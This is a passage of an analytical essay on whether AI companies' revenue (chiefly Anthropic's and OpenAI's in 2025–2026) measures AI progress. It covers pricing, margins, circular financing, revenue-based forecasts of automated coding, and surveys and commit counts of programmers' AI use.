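Revenue has fallen by $250, or a quarter, but customers are better off. They save $500 on the tokens they would have bought anyway. The extra 50 million tokens were worth between $5 and $10 per million to them, since they bought these tokens at the new price but not at the old one. If the average was $7.50 per million, customers gain another $125, for a total of $625. When the price halves, revenue rises only if use more than doubles.

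So far, cuts like this have had little effect on Anthropic's figures. The company reported that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have been $17.6 billion and growth about 52% instead of 47%. But this adjustment leaves out improvements in quality, which also lower the effective price. For example, a new model might cost the same per token as the old one but make half as many mistakes.

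Revenue can also overstate growth in AI use. A company with the only model good enough for some job can charge more for it, which raises revenue without anyone getting more work done. A shortage of computing power would have a similar effect if it let sellers stop offering discounts. Estimating how much more AI people are using therefore requires data on prices as well as revenue.

### Selling below cost

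Investors have put enormous sums into AI companies, and critics suspect that customers buy so much because this money lets the companies charge less than their costs. If a company spends 10 cents answering a request and charges 5, the sale is evidence that the answer was worth at least 5 cents to the customer, but not that it was worth the 10 cents spent producing it. Revenue from sales below cost therefore still tells us something about value to customers, but they would buy less at a price that covered the cost.

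Profit figures help here, and Anthropic's are reassuring. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion running its models for customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). That excludes the cloud platforms' cut, research and most of the staff, but the remaining revenue leaves a lot of room to cover them. Parekh calculates that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, when the company made an operating profit of $974 million.

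Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, partly because of $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, the company mainly blamed computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than the capacity it normally reserves 12 to 18 months ahead. It needed the extra computing because demand was higher than planned. Excluding stock-based pay and the charitable charges, its margin was 15%, down from 19%. These figures would be unlikely if the company were relying on low prices to attract customers, although an average can hide losses on some customers, such as flat-fee subscribers who run agents all day. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay by use, so heavy use doesn't lead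 to losses in the same way.

OpenAI is harder to judge. Its operating loss last quarter was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore, or about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. But that loss includes the cost of research on future models and of serving free users, so OpenAI could be making a profit on every token it sells and still lose this much.

Some loss figures are useless for measuring AI progress. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, five times its revenue, but about $72.4 billion of that came from notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

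### Money that goes in a circle

A related worry is that AI companies and their suppliers are passing the same money back and forth. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* points out that Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply its computing. They also resell its models.

If a cloud provider invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it all on renting the provider's servers, the provider's sales rise by $10 billion even though no outside customer has bought anything. The developer's revenue doesn't change, because the $10 billion counts as funding when it arrives and as an expense when it is spent. To inflate the developer's revenue, the investor would have to buy the developer's products or fund other companies that do.

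Circular financing is therefore a stronger objection to measuring AI demand by chip or cloud sales than by AI developers' revenue. It can still affect developers indirectly, because a company with generous suppliers can afford to charge less. Cash flow is one way to check. Anthropic's operations generated a net $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion a year earlier. Customers were therefore covering its day-to-day costs without help from investors, but they were not yet paying for its expansion. Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in financing in the same six months, and by the end of September it had commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

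Suppliers and lenders also depend on AI companies' revenue. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's deals with three chip companies implied about $1.3 trillion of spending within a decade, and presumed that some of it would be funded by revenue or by debt raised against revenue. If revenue fell short, OpenAI would have to scale back its plans, and its later models might be weaker.

### Reluctant users and loyal customers

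People who use AI tools at work rarely pay for them. An employer may buy subscriptions because its competitors have, and staff may then use tokens mainly to satisfy their managers, as happened in the tokenmaxxing of early 2026. Gardea argues in *AI Has a Measurement Problem* that AI companies can't separate lasting demand from this "performative" kind, and considers what would happen if 15–20% of business use turned out to be performative and disappeared.

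If Anthropic lost a fifth of its usage-based business revenue, and that revenue still made up 80% of the total, its third-quarter revenue would fall by 16%, from $17 billion to about $14.3 billion. That drop would be noticeable but not devastating, since revenue would still be ten times what it was a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue also grew by almost half that quarter, even though it followed the spending caps of early summer, which is evidence against a larger loss. Gardea adds that companies are cutting as blindly as they once spent, so a cut doesn't prove that the use was worthless.

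Over a longer period, customer retention can separate products that people try from products that they keep. The usual measure is this:

net revenue retention = this year's revenue from last year's customers / last year's revenue from the same customers

Two companies could each grow from $100 million to $200 million in revenue in a year for different reasons. At the first, every old customer stays and spends twice as much, so its net revenue retention is 200%. At the second, old customers spend only $40 million and new ones spend $160 million, so its retention is 40%. Their revenue growth is identical, but most of the second company's old customers were disappointed, found something better or no longer needed the product, and its growth will end when it runs out of people who haven't tried it.

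Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers use less or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue for that quarter. Kahn treats this as a danger for investors, because Anthropic owes its suppliers money whether or not customers stay. But it also makes revenue a better measure of usefulness, since nearly all of it comes from customers who could have stopped paying. This advantage may shrink as Anthropic offers cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. A customer in the third year of such a contract may be paying for something it no longer wants. Businesses that have built their software around one model also have reasons to stay that have little to do with its quality.

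### Free use and what users gain

ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users at the start of December 2026. It had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025, so most people who use it pay nothing. OpenAI's subscription revenue therefore doesn't reflect the benefit free users get, such as help understanding a tax form or a rash.

Advertising brings in some money from free users, but advertisers pay for attention, so this revenue doesn't measure how useful a chatbot is. A chatbot that took twice as long to give a useful answer could show twice as many advertisements and earn more from them, despite being less useful. OpenAI's advertising run rate has reached $3 billion, about 6% of its total, according to Huxiu.

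Paying customers also value the product at more than its price, or they wouldn't buy it. This difference is called consumer surplus. Epoch AI mentions one estimate that consumer surplus from AI is about ten times revenue, though such estimates are very uncertain. Nobody observes surplus directly, so economists may ask people how much they would want to be paid to give up a service for a month. The answers depend a lot on how they ask the question.

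Revenue grows at the same rate as AI's total benefit only if sellers capture a constant share of that benefit, and competition changes the share. Suppose AI is worth $1 trillion a year to its users and sellers capture 10% of that, or $100 billion. Two years later it is worth $2 trillion, but cheap rivals have cut the sellers' share to 5%. An investor would be right to call this stagnation, since revenue is still $100 billion, but AI's value to users has doubled.

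### Winning customers from a rival

A company's revenue can also grow quickly while the industry's total revenue stays flat. Suppose one developer sells $80 million of AI services and another sells $20 million. If the smaller one releases a slightly better model and takes half of its rival's business, its revenue triples to $60 million, but customers still spend $100 million in total.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several versions of its Opus model, their concerns about how its Fable model retained data, and the impressive performance of OpenAI's Astra. Summer may also have been a quiet season. If this is right, some of the slowdown came from a competitor's better model, so it is not a sign that AI was improving more slowly.

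Adding the companies' revenue together removes most of the effect of customers switching between them, which is why You and Bye emphasise the combined figure. Switching also can't account for much of the growth in 2026. Anthropic's run rate rose by $56 billion between the start of the year and the end of July. OpenAI's entire run rate at the start of the year was about $21 billion, so even if Anthropic had taken all of OpenAI's customers, that would have explained less than half of the rise. But OpenAI's run rate nearly doubled over roughly the same months, and in the third quarter both companies grew by about half.

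Total revenue for the whole industry would be a better measure still, but it is harder to calculate. If a programmer pays $20 for a coding tool and the toolmaker passes $12 of that to Anthropic, adding the two companies' revenues gives $32, though the programmer spent only $20. Exponential View, a research group that removes such double counting, estimated the generative AI industry's run rate at around $175 billion in June 2026. This estimate still leaves out a lot of AI use, because a company that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines pays a chipmaker and an electricity supplier but no AI developer. If many customers did this, industry revenue could fall while use rose.

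### From revenue to capability

The rise from $30 billion to $105 billion is strong evidence that AI products became more useful to paying customers, or useful to more of them. The effects of accounting, padding and switching are all too small to explain the increase, and Anthropic's share of the increase came from prices well above the cost of running the models. Most of these customers are businesses that can leave, and many should have left by now if they were badly wrong about what they were getting.

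Revenue growth doesn't measure how much the models improved, because revenue can jump when a model crosses a threshold of usefulness or when someone finds the right product for it. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, most of it before it launched ChatGPT that November. In 2023 its revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year, about 36 times as much. The models improved over that period, especially with GPT-4, but much of the growth came from letting anyone talk to one on a web page. You and Bye suggest that the 2026 surge may have had a similar origin, in coding agents that became good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

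Revenue can also stay flat while benchmark scores rise. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, tied for the top of the ECI, yet OpenAI insiders partly blame its poor reception for the company's flat sales. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it. The poor reception fits Epoch's tests on real work, where Claude Fable 5.2 did much better, so in this case revenue matches the practical tests and not the benchmarks. But the reception can't fully explain the flat sales, because OpenAI's run rate had already been flat for about six weeks when the model came out, and Anthropic and Google were competing hard for the same customers.

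Spending on a particular model is more informative about capability than a company's total revenue. According to Huxiu, GPT-6.2 had 5.9% of API spending soon after its release, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. Both releases count as progress on the benchmarks, but customers were much less willing to pay for GPT-6.2.

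## Forecasting from revenue growth

AI revenue has grown so fast that some researchers use it to forecast when AI could transform the economy. They assume the current growth rate will hold and calculate when AI revenue would equal a large share of world economic output.

### The six-year calculation

You and Bye give a simple version. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $100 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of world output. If their revenue triples every year, it grows 9-fold in two years, 81-fold in four and 729-fold in six, so it would match today's world economy a little after that. The general formula is:

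years needed = ln(world output / revenue) / ln(annual growth factor)

The table starts from $105 billion in August 2026 and holds world output at $110 trillion. The slowest rate comes from Epoch AI, which looked at seven American companies that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue within a decade. Their median growth was 1.3-fold a year.

| Annual growth | Basis for the rate | Years needed | Date reached |
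| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5-fold | OpenAI and Anthropic, January to August 2026 | 3.5 | early 2030 |
| 4.7-fold | The same companies in 2025 | 4.5 | early 2031 |
| 3-fold | You and Bye's illustration | 6.3 | late 2032 |
| 2-fold | A sharp slowdown | 10 | 2036 |
| 1.3-fold | Large companies in the past | 27 | 2053 |

The starting figure matters much less than the growth rate. If revenue tripled each year, doubling the starting figure would bring the forecast date forward by less than eight months. The dispute over gross and net reporting therefore hardly affects this kind of forecast.

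You and Bye call their calculation very naive and not a reasonable forecast. They would normally expect an industry of this size to run out of easy improvements and new customers, and its growth to fall from 3-fold a year to 2-fold, then to 50%, and eventually to the 20–30% of today's technology giants. They use the calculation to show that within about six years, either growth slows or AI dramatically reshapes the economy.

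Revenue is also not directly comparable to world output, because gross domestic product (GDP) counts only the value each company adds, after subtracting what it buys from other companies. If an AI developer spends $60 of every $100 it earns on rented servers and electricity, its own contribution to GDP is at most $40. And a world in which AI did most of the work would probably produce far more than $110 trillion, so the output figure that revenue is compared with would rise too.

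### Better models and wider use

The main difficulty is that revenue grows both because models improve and because more people start using existing models. Growth from new users slows considerably after a few years, whereas better models can keep creating new uses as long as they improve. A forecaster needs to know how much growth comes from each source, but revenue figures don't separate them.

One way to approach this is to estimate how much revenue the current models could earn if everyone who could benefit from them used them:

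potential revenue = value of the work AI can help with × productivity gain × share that sellers keep

Epoch AI made a rough estimate of this kind in 2025. It assumed that people could do about 20% of the world's work remotely, which is worth about $22 trillion a year, that existing and near-term products would make this work 10% more productive, and that sellers would keep 10% of the gain. This gave a revenue ceiling of $220 billion a year. Wider adoption moves revenue towards such a ceiling, which rises as AI improves.

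By June 2026 the whole generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year, or 80% of the estimated ceiling. Wider adoption could add little more revenue if the estimate still held, but its inputs were guesses, and models have improved since. A productivity gain of 50% instead of 10% would raise the ceiling to $1.1 trillion, so the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the market is nearly full.

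### Stacked S-curves

A new product often spreads along an S-curve. Sales grow slowly at first, then quickly as people copy each other, and level off once most potential customers have it. If a second product opens a larger market as the first market fills up, combined sales can look like a single exponential.

Suppose an invented industry has three markets, worth $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Each opens two years after the one before, when models become good enough for it. Sellers reach 10% of each market in its first year, 50% in the second, 90% in the third and all of it in the fourth.

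| Year | Revenue if the third market opens | Growth | Revenue if it never opens | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1 billion | | $1 billion | |
| 2 | $5 billion | 5.0-fold | $5 billion | 5.0-fold |
| 3 | $19 billion | 3.8-fold | $19 billion | 3.8-fold |
| 4 | $60 billion | 3.2-fold | $60 billion | 3.2-fold |
| 5 | $200 billion | 3.3-fold | $100 billion | 1.7-fold |
| 6 | $610 billion | 3.1-fold | $110 billion | 1.1-fold |

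Both industries have the same revenue until the end of year 4, so nobody could tell from the sales figures that one was about to stall. To forecast year 5, an analyst would have to know whether models were about to become capable enough for the third market.

In You and Bye's interpretation, ChatGPT and the better coding agents that arrived around Claude Opus 4.5 each crossed a threshold and started a new period of revenue growth. Growth slowed after the ChatGPT threshold, and OpenAI's revenue tripled in 2024.

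The second threshold was probably less sudden than this suggests. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) quotes an Anthropic announcement from September 2025, before Opus 4.5 came out. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, already had a revenue run rate of over $500 million, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. By April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) came out, the run rate had passed $2.5 billion. Opus 4.5 may have sped up growth that was already fast.

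People can also easily find a threshold to explain any jump in revenue after it happens, so the explanation would be more convincing if somebody named the next threshold in advance. You and Bye suggest two candidates: agents that can take on large projects, and agents that automate office work well beyond programming.

### One last spurt or a series of thresholds

If coding agents were the last big threshold for some time, revenue should keep growing but slow down each year. If there are more thresholds ahead, growth should stay near 3-fold, probably in bursts that follow new kinds of product. Using You and Bye's figures for a maturing industry, the two hypotheses give roughly these combined run rates for OpenAI and Anthropic:

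| | August 2026 | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One last spurt (2-fold, then 1.5-fold) | $105 billion | $210 billion | $315 billion |
| A series of thresholds (3-fold each year) | $105 billion | $315 billion | $945 billion |

Revenue growth in 2028 is a better test of whether AI is crossing a series of thresholds than growth in 2027. Many companies have only just started using coding agents, so 2027 could be a very good year even without another threshold. A very good 2028 would be harder to explain without one. The source of the growth also helps test this, since a series of thresholds should bring in large amounts of money from work other than programming.

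You and Bye make a milder prediction for the $300 billion mark. If combined revenue passes it by August 2027 and benchmark scores have also risen quickly, they expect AI to eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, even if capabilities then stop improving.

The evidence since August is mixed. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, well above the 32% a quarter needed to triple each year, but OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. To keep their combined run rate on the tripling path through November, Anthropic's would have needed to rise from $65 billion at the end of July to about $101 billion. That is growth of about 39% a quarter, somewhat slower than its third-quarter pace.

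Slower growth wouldn't prove that the thresholds had run out. A shortage of computing power can hold revenue down while demand is rising, and a developer that keeps its best model in-house earns nothing from selling it.

### Is revenue better to extrapolate than benchmarks?

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI will reach particular levels of ability. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) started from METR's time horizons, but the group also tried extrapolating revenue. It found that revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

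They gave the result some weight but trusted capability trends more. They wrote that revenue trends change all the time, and they wanted to predict what drives the changes. They were also unsure what level of revenue would correspond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A reader of the forecast questioned this ranking, arguing that revenue is much harder to game than a benchmark. The reader also argued that revenue has a more obvious endpoint, because AI that can do all work should earn close to world GDP, while it is less clear what time horizon would amount to AGI.

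One author replied by asking whose revenue to use, since OpenAI's and the chipmaker Nvidia's give different dates. A bigger problem was the assumption of constant growth. Start-ups usually slow down as they get larger, so forecasters should expect a slowdown by default. But a forecaster who relied on the history of start-ups would conclude that AGI will never arrive, because no start-up has ever grown to the size of the world economy. Choosing between constant growth and a slowdown still requires thinking about what AI will be able to do.

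The author's argument about growth is more convincing. The invented industry above has the same weakness, since four years of sales can't show whether the third market will open. Both sides are partly right about the endpoint. GDP is a clear number, but competition could leave AI sellers with only a small part of the value they create. If AI did all the world's work and sellers kept 10%, revenue would stop growing at about $11 trillion. With revenue tripling each year, lowering the endpoint from $110 trillion to $11 trillion brings the forecast date forward by about two years. That is a large error, but smaller than the one from guessing the growth rate wrong.

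Another author agreed that the capability model was better but didn't think the gap was huge, and used a mixture of the two methods. The discussion also produced a more modest use for revenue. Most companies don't repeatedly transform their products after the first success, so unusually persistent growth would suggest that AI developers do. Revenue that was still more than doubling each year at around $100 billion would be a sign of this. Anthropic came close in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was running at $68 billion a year and growing at an annualized rate of 4.7-fold. OpenAI did not come close, because its revenue was flat at $50 billion.

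### Linking revenue to automated coding

In August 2026 the project gave revenue a larger role. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. They count it as having arrived when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. You and Bye point to the project's work as a way to connect AI revenue with the automation of coding and AI research.

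The revenue method has two steps. The first relates the leading developer's annualised revenue to the capability of its models, measured on the ECI. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points:

future revenue = current revenue × 10^(gain in ECI / 15)

A gain of 5 points would therefore multiply revenue by about 2.2. The second step is to guess how much the leading company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder. The model then converts that revenue into an ECI score and estimates when AI will reach that score.

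Basing the forecast on capability instead of the date lets it respond to events. If companies build data centres more slowly, projected ECI and revenue also grow more slowly. If AI speeds up AI research, both grow faster.

The project assumes that the ECI is currently growing by 15 points a year. At that pace, the historical relationship implies that revenue grows 10-fold annually, as Anthropic's has for several years. The project expects revenue growth to slow soon and uses 5- to 7-fold as its central estimate. A tenfold rise in revenue would then correspond to a gain of about 18 to 21 ECI points instead of 15.

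When revenue is growing fast, the forecast date depends only weakly on the revenue level chosen as the endpoint. Suppose the leading company earns $68 billion a year and its revenue grows 6-fold annually. If automated coding arrives when annual revenue reaches $300 billion, it is about 10 months away, and if it arrives at $3 trillion, it is about 25 months away. A tenfold difference in the endpoint therefore moves the date by about 15 months.

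The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the formula leaves out other influences on revenue, such as profit margins and the share of computing power a developer uses to serve customers rather than train models. Revenue might also not be an exponential function of the ECI. Lewis's objection to capability scales also applies, because the formula treats 15 points as the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

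At best, the formula describes an average over many releases. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 5 points higher on the ECI than its predecessor. OpenAI's run rate did not rise, though customers had only a few weeks to respond.

The authors combined revenue with two other methods, one based on time horizons and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They gave the most weight to the last, because it is clearer what speed-up would correspond to full automation. All three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing their parameters, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods are also not fully independent, because each one estimates how capable an Automated Coder must be and then uses the same model of capability growth to get a date. A mistake in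 that model would shift all three dates together.

The authors shared a model but disagreed considerably about when the Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

Within three months, direct evidence from inside a laboratory had replaced the revenue method. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew mainly on METR's examination of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. All of them now expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. None of the simple extrapolations in the November post used revenue.

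### How earlier revenue forecasts fared

Nearly everyone underestimated AI companies' revenue in 2025. In February, nine people answered Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025), a forecasting question on the three companies' total annualised revenue at the end of the year. Their median was $18.2 billion, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from $13.8 billion to $26.2 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached about $30 billion.

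A simple extrapolation would have done little better. The two companies' combined revenue had grown 3.1-fold in 2024 and began 2025 at $6.5 billion, so another year at that rate would have taken it to about $20 billion. That estimate would have been too low because revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025.

A larger survey had similar results. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that its participants underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. The participants also expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached only 81%. According to Epoch AI's review of the survey, they tended to expect powerful AI fairly soon. Even so, they underestimated revenue in the same year that they overestimated a benchmark score, which makes it hard to see revenue as simply a delayed version of benchmark scores.

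Forecasts for OpenAI alone were more accurate. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that the company's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. In October, Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) extended the existing trend and correctly predicted that the figure would exceed $20 billion, though only a few months of the year remained.

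OpenAI's own projections have a mixed record. In the third quarter of 2025, it expected revenue of $13 billion that year and then expected it to grow 2.3-fold in 2026, 2-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, reaching almost $100 billion. Epoch AI thought this unlikely because it found no company that had grown from around $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue in three years. The fastest American companies to do so, Tesla and Meta, took seven.

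So far OpenAI is ahead of that plan, which implied about $30 billion of revenue for 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, 50% more than in the second quarter, which puts the second at about $6.7 billion. If its annual run rate stays at $50 billion, the fourth quarter will add $12.5 billion. Those three quarters total about $29 billion, so the year would fall short of the plan only if first-quarter revenue was less than about $1 billion.

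But OpenAI had raised its expectations in the meantime, so the same year's sales could beat one of its forecasts and miss another. The $50 billion run rate at the end of November was 20% below its internal target, so the target must have been about $62 billion.

Outsiders may also be wrong about a company's current revenue. AI shares fell on 8 October after a report that OpenAI was earning much less than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). The company then tried to reassure investors with a revenue target (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*). An error like this matters most when it affects the growth rate. If the two companies' combined run rate in August was really $95 billion instead of $105 billion, it had been growing 6.4-fold a year in 2026 instead of 7.5-fold.

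All these forecasts either looked ahead by about a year at most or have had only about a year in which to be tested, so they provide little evidence of how well anyone can extrapolate revenue for six years. OpenAI's longer forecast is for much slower growth than in You and Bye's illustration. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company expected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, or about 1.85-fold growth a year from 2025. Tripling every year from the same starting point would give about $3.2 trillion, more than eleven times as much.

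## How many programmers use AI, and how much code it writes

Coding agents probably drove much of the rise in AI revenue in 2026, and the programmers who use them are unusually easy to study. They tend to try new tools early, and many can switch to another model by changing a setting. They also keep a dated history of who changed each piece of code, much of it public, and nobody has a comparable archive of the work of lawyers or nurses.

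### Surveys of developers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, began asking about AI tools in its annual survey in 2023. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used them that year, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The last two figures are not quite comparable because the survey changed from a yes-or-no question to one about how often people used AI, and even "infrequently" now counts as a yes, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* gives a 2025 figure of 84%, which includes people who only planned to use AI.

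Other surveys have found higher figures. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme on software teams, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025 and found that 90% used AI (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*). JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reported in November 2026 that 96% of 28,945 working developers did, according to a machine-written summary by DoNews, *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026).

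People choose whether to answer such surveys, and Waters (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own channels, which favours its most engaged users. This could bias the result in either direction, because enthusiasts for new tools may be keener to answer, but people who now ask a chatbot have less reason to visit the site. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they visited less for simple questions. The number of responses also fell, from nearly 50,000 in 2025 to 30,903.

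Non-users may also skip the questions about AI. Of the 14,304 people who answered the 2026 question on trust, only 74 chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools". That would imply adoption of at least 99.5%, but more than half of the survey's respondents didn't answer the question. Many of them had stopped the survey early, since only 18,876 people answered the question about job satisfaction.

Trust is harder still to compare over time. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier. Most of that jump could come from the choice of answers. In 2025 the survey asked whether people trusted the accuracy of AI output. In 2026 they chose between these statements:

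| Answer in 2026 | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

In DORA's 2025 survey, 90% of respondents used AI but only 24% placed much trust in it, according to Digital Watch's *AI transforms software development according to DORA 2025 report*. A developer who thinks AI is often wrong, and so checks everything, could truthfully have picked the most popular answer about trust. People evidently use tools they don't trust if mistakes are easy to find.

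### Signed commits and pull requests

Public code gives evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Programmers record each set of changes as a commit, and some coding agents add a line to the commit's description that names the agent as a co-author. In early 2026, METR (2026) cited an estimate that Claude Code was the author of about 4% of commits on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) gives the weekly counts:

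| Week | Public commits | Signed by Claude Code | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 September 2025 | 27.7 million | 180,000 | 0.7% |
| 16 March 2026 | 57.8 million | 2.6 million | 4.5% |

Claude Code's commits rose about 14-fold, but its share of all commits rose about 7-fold because the total number of commits doubled. AI may have contributed to that doubling, but signed commits account for only 2.4 million of the 30 million added, and the counts don't show how much of the rest was unsigned AI work.

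Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports that 17.5% of new public pull requests on GitHub carried Claude Code's mark at the start of December. This can't be compared with the 4% figure, which is a share of commits, because a pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into a project. Amplifying also counted 3.8 million Claude Code commits in its latest week, which is 6.6% of the March total. If the total has kept growing, Claude Code's current share of commits is lower than 6.6%. Its share has probably grown since the spring, but there is no good evidence that it has quadrupled.

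The choice of unit also affects comparisons between agents. In the same week, agents from the company Cursor opened about seven times as many pull requests as Devin, a rival, but made only twice as many commits.

All these counts miss a lot of AI use. They exclude private code, where most companies do their work. OpenAI's Codex leaves no public mark when a programmer runs it locally, and projects that combine several commits into one can lose the signatures. Trackers can also stop detecting an agent's work. Amplifying recorded 9 pull requests in a week from Google's agent Jules, a fall of nearly 100% in four weeks, which seems more likely to reflect a detection failure than a collapse in use.

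The measured share of commits involving AI can depend more on which projects are sampled than on how many kinds of AI signature are counted. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories (project archives) behind widely used open-source packages. The share of commits that declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. It was 4.13% for the first half of 2026, whereas the analyst firm RedMonk had found under 1% in fifteen large projects. Counting more kinds of signature explained about half a percentage point of the difference, and using a different sample explained about three. Even in the larger sample, ten repositories supplied 41% of the commits that declared AI involvement, and the median active repository had none.

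The same scan hints at how much use goes undeclared. It found 353 repositories with instruction files for coding agents, and 125 of them had no signed commit all year. Some of the 125 may never have used the agents, but it would be surprising if none had.

Commit counts can also mislead about how much code agents write. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Much?* that commits made with coding agents are larger than those by people alone. If agents made 5% of commits and theirs were three times as long, they would have written about 14% of the lines. But commit counts can overstate agents' contribution, because a signature doesn't mean that the agent did all the work, and an agent that needs four more commits to fix its own mistake is counted five times.

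### Classifiers and self-reported shares

Classifiers can look for AI-written code that nobody has signed. Researchers train one on code from before AI coding tools existed and on code they know a model wrote, and it picks up differences in style. Its mistakes then affect the total:

share flagged = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

Suppose AI wrote 20% of the code, and the classifier detects 80% of that but also flags 10% of human code. It will flag 24% of all the code (16% written by AI and 8% by people). If AI had written nothing, the classifier would still flag 10%. Researchers can correct for this if they know both error rates, but the rates change as new models write differently and as programmers edit AI drafts or copy their style.

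Companies and individuals also state how much of their code AI writes. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) begins with the popular boast that an agent writes 100% of someone's code. Between May and July 2026, JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers what share of their code AI writes. Cross (2026) reports the result under the headline *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, but the headline is wrong if JetBrains averaged people's answers. If one developer writes 1,000 lines without AI and another produces 9,000 lines, 90% of them with AI, their answers average 45%, but AI wrote 81% of the code.

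A company's figure for AI-written code also depends on when it counts the lines. If an agent writes 1,000 lines, and a programmer deletes 400 and rewrites 300 of the rest before release, the company could accurately report that AI wrote 100% of the first draft or 50% of the released code.

### Programmers and other workers

Programming suits AI better than most jobs. The work is already text, models are trained on huge amounts of public code, and a programmer can often find a mistake by running the program. Many programmers also earn enough that a tool costing a few hundred dollars a month pays for itself if it saves a few hours. Other professions may adopt AI more slowly if its answers are harder to check.

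The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses finds much lower AI adoption than developer surveys do. Part of the gap is real, but the Census Bureau also counts businesses, while developer surveys count individual developers. Suppose 90 firms have 5 workers each and 10 firms have 500 each. If only the large firms use AI, 10% of businesses have adopted it, but those firms employ 92% of the workers. Conversely, a firm can count as an adopter even if only one person in marketing uses a chatbot.

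### Why output rises less than adoption

Most surveys count anyone who has tried an AI tool as an adopter. Programmers rely on a tool when they hand it work they would otherwise have to do themselves. Neither adopting nor relying on AI guarantees that they produce more, partly because writing code is only part of their job.

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl devised to describe the limits of parallel computing, shows how much this matters. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

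total output = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The result is a multiple of the old output. If writing code takes 30% of a programmer's time, this gives:

| Speed of writing code | Hours for what used to take 40 | Gain in total output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times as fast | 34 | 18% |
| 5 times | 30.4 | 32% |
| 10 times | 29.2 | 37% |
| Instantaneous | 28 | 43% |

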